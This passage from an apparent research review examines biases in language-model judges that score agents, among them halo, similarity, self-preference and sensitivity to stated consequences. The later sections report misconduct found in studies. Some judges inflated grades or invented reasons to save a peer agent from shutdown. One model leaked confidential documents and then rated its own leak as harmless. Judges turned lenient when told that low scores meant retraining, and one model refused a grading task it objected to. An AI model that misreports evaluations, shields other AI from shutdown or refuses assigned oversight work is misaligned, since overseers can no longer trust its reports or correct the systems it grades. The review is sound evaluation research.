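When a judge's earlier scores influence its later ones, the obvious remedy is to ask for each score in a separate request. Sunkavalli tried this with the six cheapest judges in the audit, on 125 of the Portuguese essays. Median residual halo fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges improved. The test was not part of the original plan and the sample is small, but the drop is large enough to suggest that anchoring within an answer accounts for much of the judges' halo on this task. Earlier scores can't explain the remaining .16, which may come from a general impression that forms again in each request, or from real strengths that the Rasch model failed to remove.

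As with human raters, reducing halo in model judges doesn't necessarily make their scores more accurate. The best evidence on judges' accuracy comes from Rao and Callison-Burch, who in September 2026 tested three inexpensive models both with one score per request and with a whole rubric at a time. Each model gave 5,003 scores across nine sets of material, including learners' essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies. The researchers measured how often the scores matched human labels, but did not measure halo in these runs.

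| Judge | Cost, separate requests | Cost, whole rubric | Ratio | Accuracy change with whole rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | 1.82 | +1.5 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | 1.79 | +1.4 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | 1.23 | +0.3 points |

Separate requests cost more and, if anything, were slightly less accurate. Nearly all of the difference in accuracy comes from the learners' essays, where reading the whole rubric raised Luna's accuracy by 5.9 points and Gemini's by 6.1. Without those essays, the changes were −0.5, −0.7 and +1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Only four of the 27 comparisons, one for each judge on each set, showed a clear difference. Two were the essay gains, and the other two favoured separate requests, with which Luna was 5.3 points more accurate on answers to everyday questions and Gemini 4.5 points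 more accurate on one set of chatbot replies.

The gain on the essays may come more from reduced severity than from reduced halo. Both judges had scored the essays far too low, Luna by an average of 1.28 levels. Reading the whole rubric raised Luna's scores by about a quarter of a level. On one trait, cohesion, Luna's share of correct scores fell from 44.6% to 32.6%. The runs were eight days apart, so a change in the hosted models could also have contributed.

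On this evidence, a team that needs only an average or a pass mark has little reason to use separate requests. A team that wants to know whether an agent is weak on efficiency in particular has more reason to use them, because halo destroys that information. Neither study rated agents, so this advice is an extrapolation.

The cost will probably differ for agents too. Scoring each criterion in a separate request took 4.9 times as many requests but cost at most 1.82 times as much, largely because the judge had to reason about and explain every score under either method, and that output made up most of the bill. None of the essays, dialogues and chatbot replies exceeded 1,114 words. A trajectory can be many times longer, and sending it again for every criterion could nearly triple the cost of scoring three traits. Providers charge less for the opening of a prompt if they have just processed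 the same opening. Rao and Callison-Burch's prompts put the criterion before the text, so the discount almost never applied to the text itself with Luna. A team that puts the trajectory first and the criterion last should get the discount on the trajectory in every request after the first.

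## Similarity: scoring higher those who think alike

Asking for each score in a separate request doesn't stop a judge from favouring a worker agent that resembles it. A judge that runs on the same model as the billing agent may make the same mistake about leap years and so miss the fault in the date function. It may also give extra credit for a familiar style of code and explanation. Either would raise the agent's score, and researchers have had trouble separating similar causes in human raters.

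### Similar-to-me effects among people

In 1983 Elaine Pulakos and Kenneth Wexley reported that managers gave higher performance ratings to subordinates they perceived as similar to themselves. This correlation could arise because managers overrate people who seem similar, or because they see people who already perform well as similar to themselves. *Effects of supervisor-subordinate similarity on performance evaluations* (1985), a dissertation, compared perceived similarity with actual demographic similarity and with agreement about what earns a pay rise. Perceived similarity had the strongest relationship with ratings, which is consistent with both explanations.

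Stronger evidence comes from the Spanish judiciary, which assigns candidates to examining committees by a lottery on their surnames. *Do recruiters prefer applicants with similar skills?* (Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga, 2009) covers 27 committees and 21,405 candidates in the exams from 2003 to 2007. Candidates had to pass an oral exam mainly on civil and criminal law, then another on fields such as procedural and administrative law. The committees differed in how many members specialised in each group of subjects.

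Committees graded more harshly in the subjects they knew best. When a committee's relative knowledge of a field was one standard deviation higher, its grades in that field were 0.25 marks lower out of 25. The candidates it passed were also slightly more knowledgeable in that field, by 5% of a standard deviation. The effect is small, but the lottery makes it hard to attribute to differences between the candidates. The version published in 2012 concludes that applicants who excel in the same areas as their recruiters are significantly more likely to be hired.

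The examiners gave lower grades in their own subjects, so liking is a poor explanation for why candidates similar to them did better. Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga argue that examiners do best to set a high bar in fields where they can tell good answers from bad ones, and a lower bar where the evidence is less clear. A candidate with the same strengths as the committee clears the high bar and is weak where the bar is lower.

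Other findings about people conflict, partly because people can be similar in many ways. Bagues and Perez-Villadoniga cite research in which women on a television quiz show discriminated against men, but also research in which women applying for American science grants got higher ratings from men than from women. EHL, a Swiss hospitality school, describes a study in which basketball referees called up to 4% fewer fouls on players of their own skin colour, but EHL's own study found no similarity effect for personality. In *The Irony of Choice in Recruitment*, which had master's students screen résumés, similarity did not always make an applicant seem a better fit for the job.

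### An agent that shares the judge's mistakes

Language model judges can give similar agents higher scores even without a preference for them. Suppose three agents answer 100 multiple-choice questions. The judge has no answer key, so it answers each question itself and passes any agent's answer that matches its own. The judge gets 76 questions right.

Agents A and B answer the same 60 questions correctly, and the judge also gets those right. On the other questions, agent A makes the same mistake as the judge 20 times, and agent B only 4 times. Agent C answers 90 questions correctly, including all 76 that the judge gets right, and shares 5 of the judge's mistakes.

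| Agent | Questions answered correctly | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| C | 90 | 76 | 5 | 81 |

A and B are equally good, but the judge puts A 16 points ahead. The judge also rejects 14 of C's correct answers because it got those questions wrong itself. The judge's scores shrink C's lead over A from 30 points to one.

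### Measuring how alike two models are

The simplest measure of similarity is how often two models give the same answer, but it makes all accurate models look alike. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions, simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement) that removes this expected agreement:

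CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For one question, observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same answer option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. The formula uses the average of this chance over all questions. Unlike some older measures, observed agreement counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

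Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

chance agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × average of 1 / (n − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities the two models give to the correct option, and n is the number of options in a question. The first part covers cases where both models are right, and the second covers cases where both happen to choose the same wrong option. The denominator of CAPA, 1 − chance agreement, is the most agreement two models could have beyond chance.

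In the example, suppose each question has five options and the models are certain of their answers. The judge and agent A agree on 80 questions, so their observed agreement is 0.80. Their chance agreement is 0.76 × 0.60 + 0.24 × 0.40 × ¼, or 0.48, which gives a CAPA of (0.80 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48), or about 0.62. For agent B, the observed agreement is 0.64 and the CAPA is about 0.31. A CAPA of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

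### Nine judges and 39 models

Goel and colleagues tested whether judges gave higher scores to models that had a higher CAPA with them. They took 8,707 questions that also make sense without answer options from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions in 14 subjects. Each of 39 models answered every question twice, once by choosing an option and once in free text. Goel and colleagues used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges, all Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 or Ministral models, then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without a reference answer.

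The correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84 across nine judges. That figure is inflated, because accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. Goel and colleagues therefore recalculated the correlation with accuracy held constant. It ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and was significant for every judge. Similarity mattered more for small judges than for large ones.

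The bias could change a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, but on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama 3.1 70B got 51%.

The study does not prove that similarity caused the higher scores. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is an imperfect control, because a model may write better free-text answers than its multiple-choice results suggest. Goel and colleagues say that a causal test would need a way to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable. The judges are also old models that marked single answers, so applying the findings to worker agents is an extrapolation.

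### How common shared mistakes are

The judge can overrate agent A only if the two models choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) shows that models often do. On one public leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

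Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, with its answers as the answer key, as in the example. The judges overrated less accurate models, particularly those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. This setup simplifies real judging, in which a judge that reads an agent's reasoning may correct its own first answer.

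Both research groups found that more accurate models share more mistakes, even when they come from different developers. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy and found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. Li's judges may therefore have accepted more failed patches from stronger coding agents partly because those agents make more of the mistakes that a strong judge would make, and not only because their mistakes are subtler.

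Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied judges that had to reason about an answer before accepting it. They tested 37 openly available models on nine sets of problems, including maths, Sudoku and science questions. The more a judge's own solutions resembled another model's in wording and content, the more of that model's wrong answers it accepted. This held both within a family (a developer's line of related models) and across families.

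Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. In two Qwen families, training models to reason likewise made them accept more of their own wrong answers but improved their checking of other families' work.

### When the judge wrote the answer itself

Early research proposed two explanations for self-preference, the extreme case of similarity bias. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that judges better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Wataoka and colleagues argued the same year that the cause was familiarity, because judges prefer text that is predictable to them (low perplexity), and their own text usually is. Under this explanation, a judge could favour its own work without recognising it.

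Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, questioned how much of the apparent self-preference was real. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one, and so may vote for its own bad answer for reasons unrelated to having written it. They therefore took cases where the judge's answer was worse than a competitor's and replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from a third model. If the judge voted for the replacement as often as for its own answer, authorship could not explain the votes.

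On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference disappeared in this comparison. The reversal was clearest on the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used. GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries 47% to 49% of the time, compared with 67% to 70% for other models' inferior summaries.

Some self-preference remained, mostly in larger models. On MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time, 19 percentage points more often than for other models' wrong answers. The gap was 3 points for the 3-billion-parameter version. The overall results were similar when Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, so a shared final answer can't explain all of the gap.

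The 89.6% is still a problem for a team that uses the scores. A judge that passes a faulty repair because it can't detect the fault has made an error, whoever wrote the repair. If it misses the faults that its own model tends to produce, its scores will favor agents running on that model.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 story ingredients from the same 200 prewritten sentences. The models then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores, and Kimi K2.6 did so by more than a point. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly, so they probably deserved the high scores Kimi gave them.

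After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, self-preference averaged 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores. The near-zero average depends on that exclusion, although another analysis of all ten judges also found no significant average effect. Judges differed considerably from one another, so an average near zero doesn't show that every judge is free of self-preference.

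### Self-preference under explicit criteria

A detailed rubric leaves a judge less room for favouritism, but Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that it doesn't remove the bias. They had 12 models judge one another's work one rubric criterion at a time. Some criteria were instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas", and others asked whether code would pass a particular test. A third, more subjective set came from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations.

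The self-preference measure uses only the criteria that a piece of work actually failed. It divides the share that a judge wrongly passes in its own work by the share it wrongly passes in work from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge misses failures in its own work twice as often.

| Judge | Checkable instructions | Code tests | Medical conversations |
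|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 on code is less alarming than it looks, because 97% of its verdicts on the code tests were correct and the ratio probably compares two small error rates. On the checkable instructions, only two of the 12 judges, neither of them GPT-5, had ratios clearly above 1. Nobody had established the correct medical verdicts, so the medical ratios use a majority vote of five of the 12 judges (all those in the table except GPT-5) as the standard. By that standard, after adjustment for its general severity, GPT-5 gave its own answers a bonus of between 4 and 5 points out of 100, which would be enough to change the order of closely matched models.

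One explanation Pombal and colleagues tested is that strong models make mistakes that are harder to spot. If so, self-preference should disappear when the comparison is limited to equally difficult cases. GPT-5's ratio on code remained between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty groups, but GPT-oss-120B's fell to 1.13 in the hardest group, which is indistinguishable from no bias. On the medical conversations, comparing GPT-5 only with models of similar quality reduced its ratio from 1.54 to 1.38. The same check removed Qwen3 235B's apparent bias. Difficulty and quality therefore explain some of the self-preference, and all of it for some judges.

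Familiarity doesn't fully explain the leniency either, because the nine openly available judges still had an average ratio of 1.48 on the code answers that were most predictable to them. Recognition fits the results better. The ratio was 1.88 for code that a judge identified as its own and 0.72 for its own code that it did not identify. This doesn't show that recognition caused the leniency, because a judge may be more likely to identify code as its own when it rates the code as correct.

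One result is hard to explain by recognition alone. GPT-oss-120B marked failed tests as passed in code by GPT-5, the only related model in the study, at 8.95 times its rate for unrelated models. For its own code, the rate was 5.97 times as high as for unrelated models. Shared mistakes would explain why GPT-oss-120B missed GPT-5's failures, though those failures may also have been harder to spot.

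### Customer service and documentation agents

Four studies from 2026 looked for similarity bias in ratings of agents, with mixed results. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models judged complaint-handling agents, and each favoured its own family above all others. The effect was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and much smaller for GPT-5.

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 score customer-service conversations by 25 agents on a seven-point scale. Opus gave higher scores in general, so they compared the gap between the two models' scores for Claude agents with the gap for other agents. The gap was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents, as it would be if, for example, Opus scored Claude agents 1.25 points higher than GPT-5.5 did and other agents 0.5 points higher.

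Bodhwani and colleagues call this self-preference, but the same gap would appear if GPT-5.5 scored Claude agents unfairly low. The gap also did little harm to the overall ranking, since Opus's order of the 25 agents correlated at 0.94 with their actual success. However, a gap of 0.75 could still push an agent over a release threshold.

The other two studies found no consistent favouritism. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a judge from the same family as a documentation agent checked 1,121 of its statements. It labelled more of them correct than a majority of three judges from other families did (279 against 245), but also far more incorrect (164 against 57). In *AgentAbstain* (2026), GPT-5.5's success rate was 52.6% with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 51.2% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55.2% with GLM-5, so the related judge's figure fell between those of the two unrelated judges.

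### Shared blind spots and liking need different remedies

People can favour those who resemble them because they like them or because they know the same things. The second cause has a clear counterpart in language model judges, which share mistakes with the agents they rate. The counterpart to liking would be giving extra credit for work in a familiar style or work that the judge recognises as its own. Both causes produce the same pattern of scores, with similar agents rated too high.

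A team can test whether a judge missed a fault or was swayed by familiar style or recognition by keeping the fault and changing who wrote the work. For the billing repair, the judge's own model and an unrelated model could each write up the same faulty date function, with their own comments and closing messages. If the judge passes both versions, it has missed the fault. If it passes only its own model's version, familiar style or recognition has probably affected the verdict.

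A judge with a blind spot needs better evidence, such as a test for 29 February or a correct solution to compare with. Rewriting the agent's message in a neutral style would not help with a blind spot, but it might help against favouritism, which a stated or implied author can also trigger. Similarly, hiding candidates' names from the Spanish committees would not have changed which subjects an examiner knew, but a mix of specialists on each committee might have evened out the standards.

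### Choosing a judge from another family

Developers often avoid self-preference by choosing a judge from another company. The results from Lu and colleagues support this practice, since models' checks generally improved other families' answers more than their own. Bias explains at most part of that difference, because strong reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, so a second check by the same model adds little.

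The fact that two models come from different companies is only a weak sign that they make different mistakes. On the smaller of Kim and colleagues' two leaderboards, sharing a developer raised the rate of identical mistakes by 2 percentage points, from about 60%. On the larger one, sharing a developer added 7 points and sharing a basic design added another 8. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

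An unrelated judge can also be less accurate. In *AgentAbstain*, the GPT-5.4 judge agreed with most human raters on 97.1% of responses, compared with 94.2% for GLM-5 and 87.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Replacing GPT-5.4 with Haiku to avoid favouring GPT-5.5 would have made the verdicts less accurate, and there was no clear sign of that bias. In Bodhwani and colleagues' test, Opus chose the less successful of two closely matched agents 31% of the time, and GPT-5.5 39%.

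Choosing a judge from a different model family does not help with errors that most language models share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), for example, LLM judges' ratings of how wordy a model was correlated at 0.87 with the length of its answers, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. The judges' ratings also matched the models' descriptions of themselves in a way that human ratings did not. Combining several judges does not remove such a shared bias. *Chain-of-Models* (2026), which has one model audit another's verdicts, found that the best auditor from another family depends on the bias it needs to detect.

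A more reliable approach is to measure how well each candidate judge catches the particular agent's mistakes. Lu and colleagues propose verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all the agent's answers that are correct. In the example with 100 questions, the judge accepts 80 of agent A's answers, of which 60 (75%) are correct, a gain of 15 points over A's own 60%. For agent B, 60 of the 64 accepted answers are correct, a gain of 34 points. The same judge is therefore more than twice as useful for filtering B's work as for filtering A's. A team needs only a set of tasks with known results to calculate this, but should repeat the calculation whenever it changes the agent's model or the judge's.

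## Authorship, working relationships and what is at stake

A judge that catches an agent's mistakes well in testing may still score that agent differently when given more information about it. Suppose the prompt for the billing repair adds that the judge's own model wrote the code, or that the company will withdraw any agent that scores below 3 for correctness. The score should stay the same in both cases because the code hasn't changed.

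Researchers can test this by giving the judge identical work and varying only the information that comes with it.

### Ratings for pay and ratings for research

In 1951 Taylor and Wherry proposed that people rate more leniently when the ratings will decide pay or promotion than when they will be used for research or an employee's development. Later studies were about evenly divided on whether this is true. Jawahar and Williams (1998), in *Where all the Children are Above Average*, pooled 22 experiments that varied the purpose of the ratings, with 57,775 participants in total. On average, ratings for pay, promotion and similar decisions were a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings for research. If ratings follow a bell curve, that difference would move an average employee to about the 63rd percentile of the research ratings.

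The gap was larger in workplaces than in laboratories, and larger when practising managers rated real subordinates. Those raters face the consequences of their ratings, so the pattern suggests that motives influence the ratings they give. *Employee Reactions to Perceived Political Motives in Performance Appraisal* cites 1987 research by Longenecker, Sims and Gioia in which supervisors said they inflated, deflated or otherwise manipulated ratings for their own goals. According to Jawahar and Williams, managers may raise ratings to reward people they like or to encourage loyalty, and lower them to punish rebellious subordinates who perform well.

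Evidence is mixed on whether this inflation also makes ratings worse at telling people apart. Jawahar and Williams cite an analysis in which job interviews predicted performance ratings better when the ratings were for research (a correlation of .47) than when they were for administrative decisions (.36). An analysis of two intelligence tests found the reverse, with correlations of .57 for research ratings and .83 for administrative ratings, but the administrative ratings covered only 581 people.

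Ratings can also drift upwards when the rater has no wish to inflate them. *Performance Evaluation Inflation+Compression* models managers who want to be accurate but mind an undeservedly low rating more than an undeservedly high one, perhaps out of sympathy. Such a manager, unable to decide between a 3 and a 4, gives the 4. Over many doubtful cases the average rises, although the manager never gives a rating he believes is wrong. If this is how leniency arises, it should be strongest where the evidence is ambiguous.

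### Telling a judge what its scores will lead to

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, ran a similar experiment on three openly available judges: Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The judges labelled 1,520 single chatbot answers, rather than agent runs, as safe or unsafe. Some answers were harmless, some were refusals, some were plainly dangerous, and some were borderline, giving partly harmful information in an innocent tone.

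The baseline instructions mentioned no consequences. Three other versions each added a short paragraph about what would happen to models with consistently low or high scores. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each version changed the share of answers the judges called unsafe on two sets of safety questions. Negative numbers mean the judges were more lenient. The figures are averages of the paper's detailed results, and they are smaller than the shifts of 2.6 to 3.0 points given in its summary.

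| Stated consequence | HarmBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Low scores lead to retraining | −3.2 | −1.1 |
| Low scores lead to permanent removal | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| High scores lead to release to millions of users | −2.8 | +0.4 |

On HarmBench, the judges became more lenient mostly about borderline answers, where the average shift was 5.9 points, which is consistent with the idea that leniency grows with doubt. The largest shift on either set was that of DeepSeek-R1, which called 33.1% of HarmBench's borderline answers unsafe at baseline and 23.3% when its instructions mentioned release to millions of users. But the same sentence made it 2.4 points stricter about WildGuard's borderline answers, so its shift on HarmBench is a poor guide to the usual effect.

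Some of the leniency also made the verdicts more accurate. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly called 10% of HarmBench's harmless answers unsafe at baseline and 7.3% under each of the three consequences.

Sympathy for the model under evaluation doesn't explain these results well, because permanent removal should then have produced more leniency than retraining, but it produced less. The prospect of release to millions of users should have made a careful judge stricter, as Gupta and colleagues had predicted, but it didn't. They suggest that training has given models a habit of avoiding conflict whenever an evaluation seems important. Another possibility is that any extra paragraph would have shifted the verdicts. The experiment can't rule this out because it didn't test the effect of adding a neutral paragraph.

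On a third set, of general questions, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 became more lenient about flawed answers but harsher about refusals, a combination that a general shift toward leniency would not produce.

Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning won't reveal this bias. But the search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should turn up now and then in reasoning about dangerous requests, so finding none is surprising and could also be the result of a faulty search.

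### When the work is in the judge's own conversation

Coding agents often write a piece of code and then review it in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the review. They say they tested ten models but list eleven, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the baseline, the model rated a patch in a fresh conversation, with the patch included in the user's message. In a second version, the patch appeared as the model's own previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model wrote the patch and rated it in one answer. The patches were for real software faults, and counted as working if they passed the projects' own tests.

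When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, it separated working ones from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in GPT-5's previous turn and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in one answer. Scores rose more for failing patches than for working ones, so changing the pass mark can't undo the shift.

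The 0.99 is very high. Li's judges also read patches without running them, and they accepted many that failed. The patches in Khullar and colleagues' test were probably easier to tell apart, and the loss on harder ones could be larger or smaller.

The bias also affected judgments of safety. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code that encouraged insecure programming and kept only the patches that followed them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it reviewed the patch as its own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes leaked confidential documents by email. It sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Shifts in the opposite direction were a fifth to a tenth as common.

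Simply stating who wrote the patch had little effect. In fresh conversations, a model's average ratings of insecure patches typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody.

The layout of the conversation alone did not cause the bias either, since Claude Sonnet 4 kept an AUROC of 0.99 when GPT-5's patches appeared as Claude's own earlier turns. The bias was strongest when the model rated work it had actually produced, in a place where that work would normally appear. Khullar and colleagues compare this with the way people stay committed to a failing course of action because they chose it, but they haven't established what happens inside the model. The pattern has exceptions, such as one set of computer tasks in which ratings shifted even though the judge had not generated the actions.

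A team that tests its judge on a fixed collection of patches by other models can easily miss the bias. The judge will look reliable in testing but do worse when it reviews its own agent's work in the same conversation.

### When a label names the author

Labels had a clearer effect in the second half of the story-ingredient experiment by Chae and colleagues. They paired a judge's own selection with another model's, choosing pairs that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. The judge then scored each selection twice more, once labeled "your own selection" and once attributed to "another language model", so one of the two labels was always false.

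The label "your own selection" raised scores by an average of 0.43 points on the seven-point scale, compared with the other label. All ten judges gave higher scores when they saw it. Who had actually made the selection had no measurable effect. Some judges rewarded work labelled as their own, while others penalised work labelled as someone else's, as these four examples show.

| Judge | Change with "your own selection" | Change with "another language model" |
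|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Chae and colleagues repeated their test with 90 research proposals that a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. In that test, the label raised the overall score by only 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, which would fit within the half-point spread that Khullar and colleagues treated as minor.

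The kind of work probably matters as well. A label has more room to influence the judge when the work has no correct score, as with a set of story ingredients, than when it either passes or fails tests, as with a patch. The proposals give some support to this, since the "own" label raised their scores for novelty and excitement, lowered those for feasibility by 0.12 points and had no clear effect on expected effectiveness. However, the two groups of researchers also used different models and prompts, and nobody has tested both kinds of work under the same conditions.

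A sentence naming the author is therefore likely to change the billing repair's correctness score by a fraction of a point at most. Asking the agent to grade the repair at the end of its own run is riskier.

### Grading an agent that could be shut down

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) examines whether a shared history with another agent affects how language models rate it. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, worked for a fictional company where some tasks involved grading another agent. A company document stated that a low grade would lead to that agent's shutdown, but nobody asked the models to prevent it.

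*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up, describes two grading tasks. In one, the judge grades the other agent from A to C based on a year of its revenue and costs. The figures show losses, which the guidelines define as a C, and a C means shutdown. In the other, the judge scores 20 of the agent's answers and reports the average. For one set of maths, science and factual questions, an average below 80% means shutdown, and accurate scoring would give an average below 80%.

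Before grading, the judge can read a memory file about 47 rounds of games it has supposedly played with the other agent. In each round, each player could cooperate or exploit the other. The file gives a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a good history, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one. The games are unrelated to the work under review.

The researchers measure inflation by comparing these runs with others in which the documents don't mention shutdown:

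inflation effect = share of runs with an inflated grade under the shutdown rule − share without the rule

If a judge inflated the grade in 30 of 100 runs with the rule and in 10 of 100 without it, the effect would be 20 percentage points. Subtracting removes the leniency and mistakes that would have happened anyway. But a run counts as inflated only if the grade clears the shutdown threshold, so a judge that raised an average from 60% to 75% would count as accurate.

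The models protected the other agent in several ways, including by inflating its grades. The widely quoted rate of up to 99% covers other kinds of protection, so it is not an estimate of how often judges inflate grades.

The inflation was at least sometimes deliberate. Kahn (2026), in the *Fortune* news report *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes private notes in which Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scores against protecting its partner. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, to lift the other agent above the threshold. A judge like this has seen the fault and chosen to excuse it, as the supervisors in Longenecker's research said they did.

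Other researchers repeated the experiments in 2026 with five of the models. They also found protection in most tasks, and more of it for agents with a better history, but the sizes of the effects were less consistent. Across the behaviours they tested, the rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, possibly because Google had changed the model.

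The replication reports 50 runs for each combination of model, task and history in one place and 100 in another, so its sample size is also unclear. A rate near 50% would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction with 50 runs, and by about 10 with 100.

### Loyalty, reluctance to harm, or the scenario

If a judge inflates grades out of loyalty to other AI systems, it should inflate them less for a person. The replication tested this by replacing the other agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, while keeping the shared history the same. Across four models, the judges protected the human colleague about as much as the AI colleague, with no significant difference. Samples of this size could miss a modest difference, but the result makes a strong loyalty to AI systems in particular unlikely.

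Reluctance to harm anyone fits more of the evidence. It would explain why models protected people as well as agents, and why they gave some protection even to agents with a bad history. It would also explain why Claude Haiku 4.5, as Kahn reports, often refused the task openly, called the shutdown "unethical" and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal. Models learn in training to avoid causing harm, and may apply this too broadly. But reluctance alone doesn't explain why a friendly history increased the protection, which looks more like a manager's favouritism towards friends.

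The scenario may also have produced some of the behaviour. A memory file about trust, placed beside a rule about shutdown, resembles the start of a story about loyalty, and a model may just continue the story. The researchers list role-playing and imitation of training text among the possible causes, but Dawn Song, who led the original work, told Kahn that they don't know the reason. Song did say that the prompts avoided stressing how important it is to achieve a goal. Google DeepMind had found that such language was behind much of the scheming in earlier shutdown tests.

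Not every model behaves this way. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 on shutdown decisions and found that some models overrode the instructions, some refused and some complied fully. A team therefore can't assume that its own judge has this bias or that it doesn't.

GPT-5-mini's ratings in the typing study seem to contradict these findings, because they stayed the same when they determined a worker's bonus. The model had no discretion in that task, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3 Pro excused wrong answers even when a question had a right one. The bonus was also small, with no threshold at which a slightly higher rating would have rescued the worker, and the prompt described no relationship with the worker. An experiment that changed one of these features at a time could show which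 matter. Until then, the bonus result is weak evidence that judges ignore consequences in general.

### What to hide from the judge

A language model judge can work without knowing whose performance it is rating or what the rating is for. By contrast, companies can't hide an employee's identity from the manager who works with them, and managers generally know what an appraisal is for. The simplest precaution is to send the trajectory to a new conversation, even when the same model is the judge. In Khullar and colleagues' results, GPT-5 reached 0.99 with this arrangement. A new conversation costs more, because a follow-up question in the agent's own conversation can reuse text the model has already processed.

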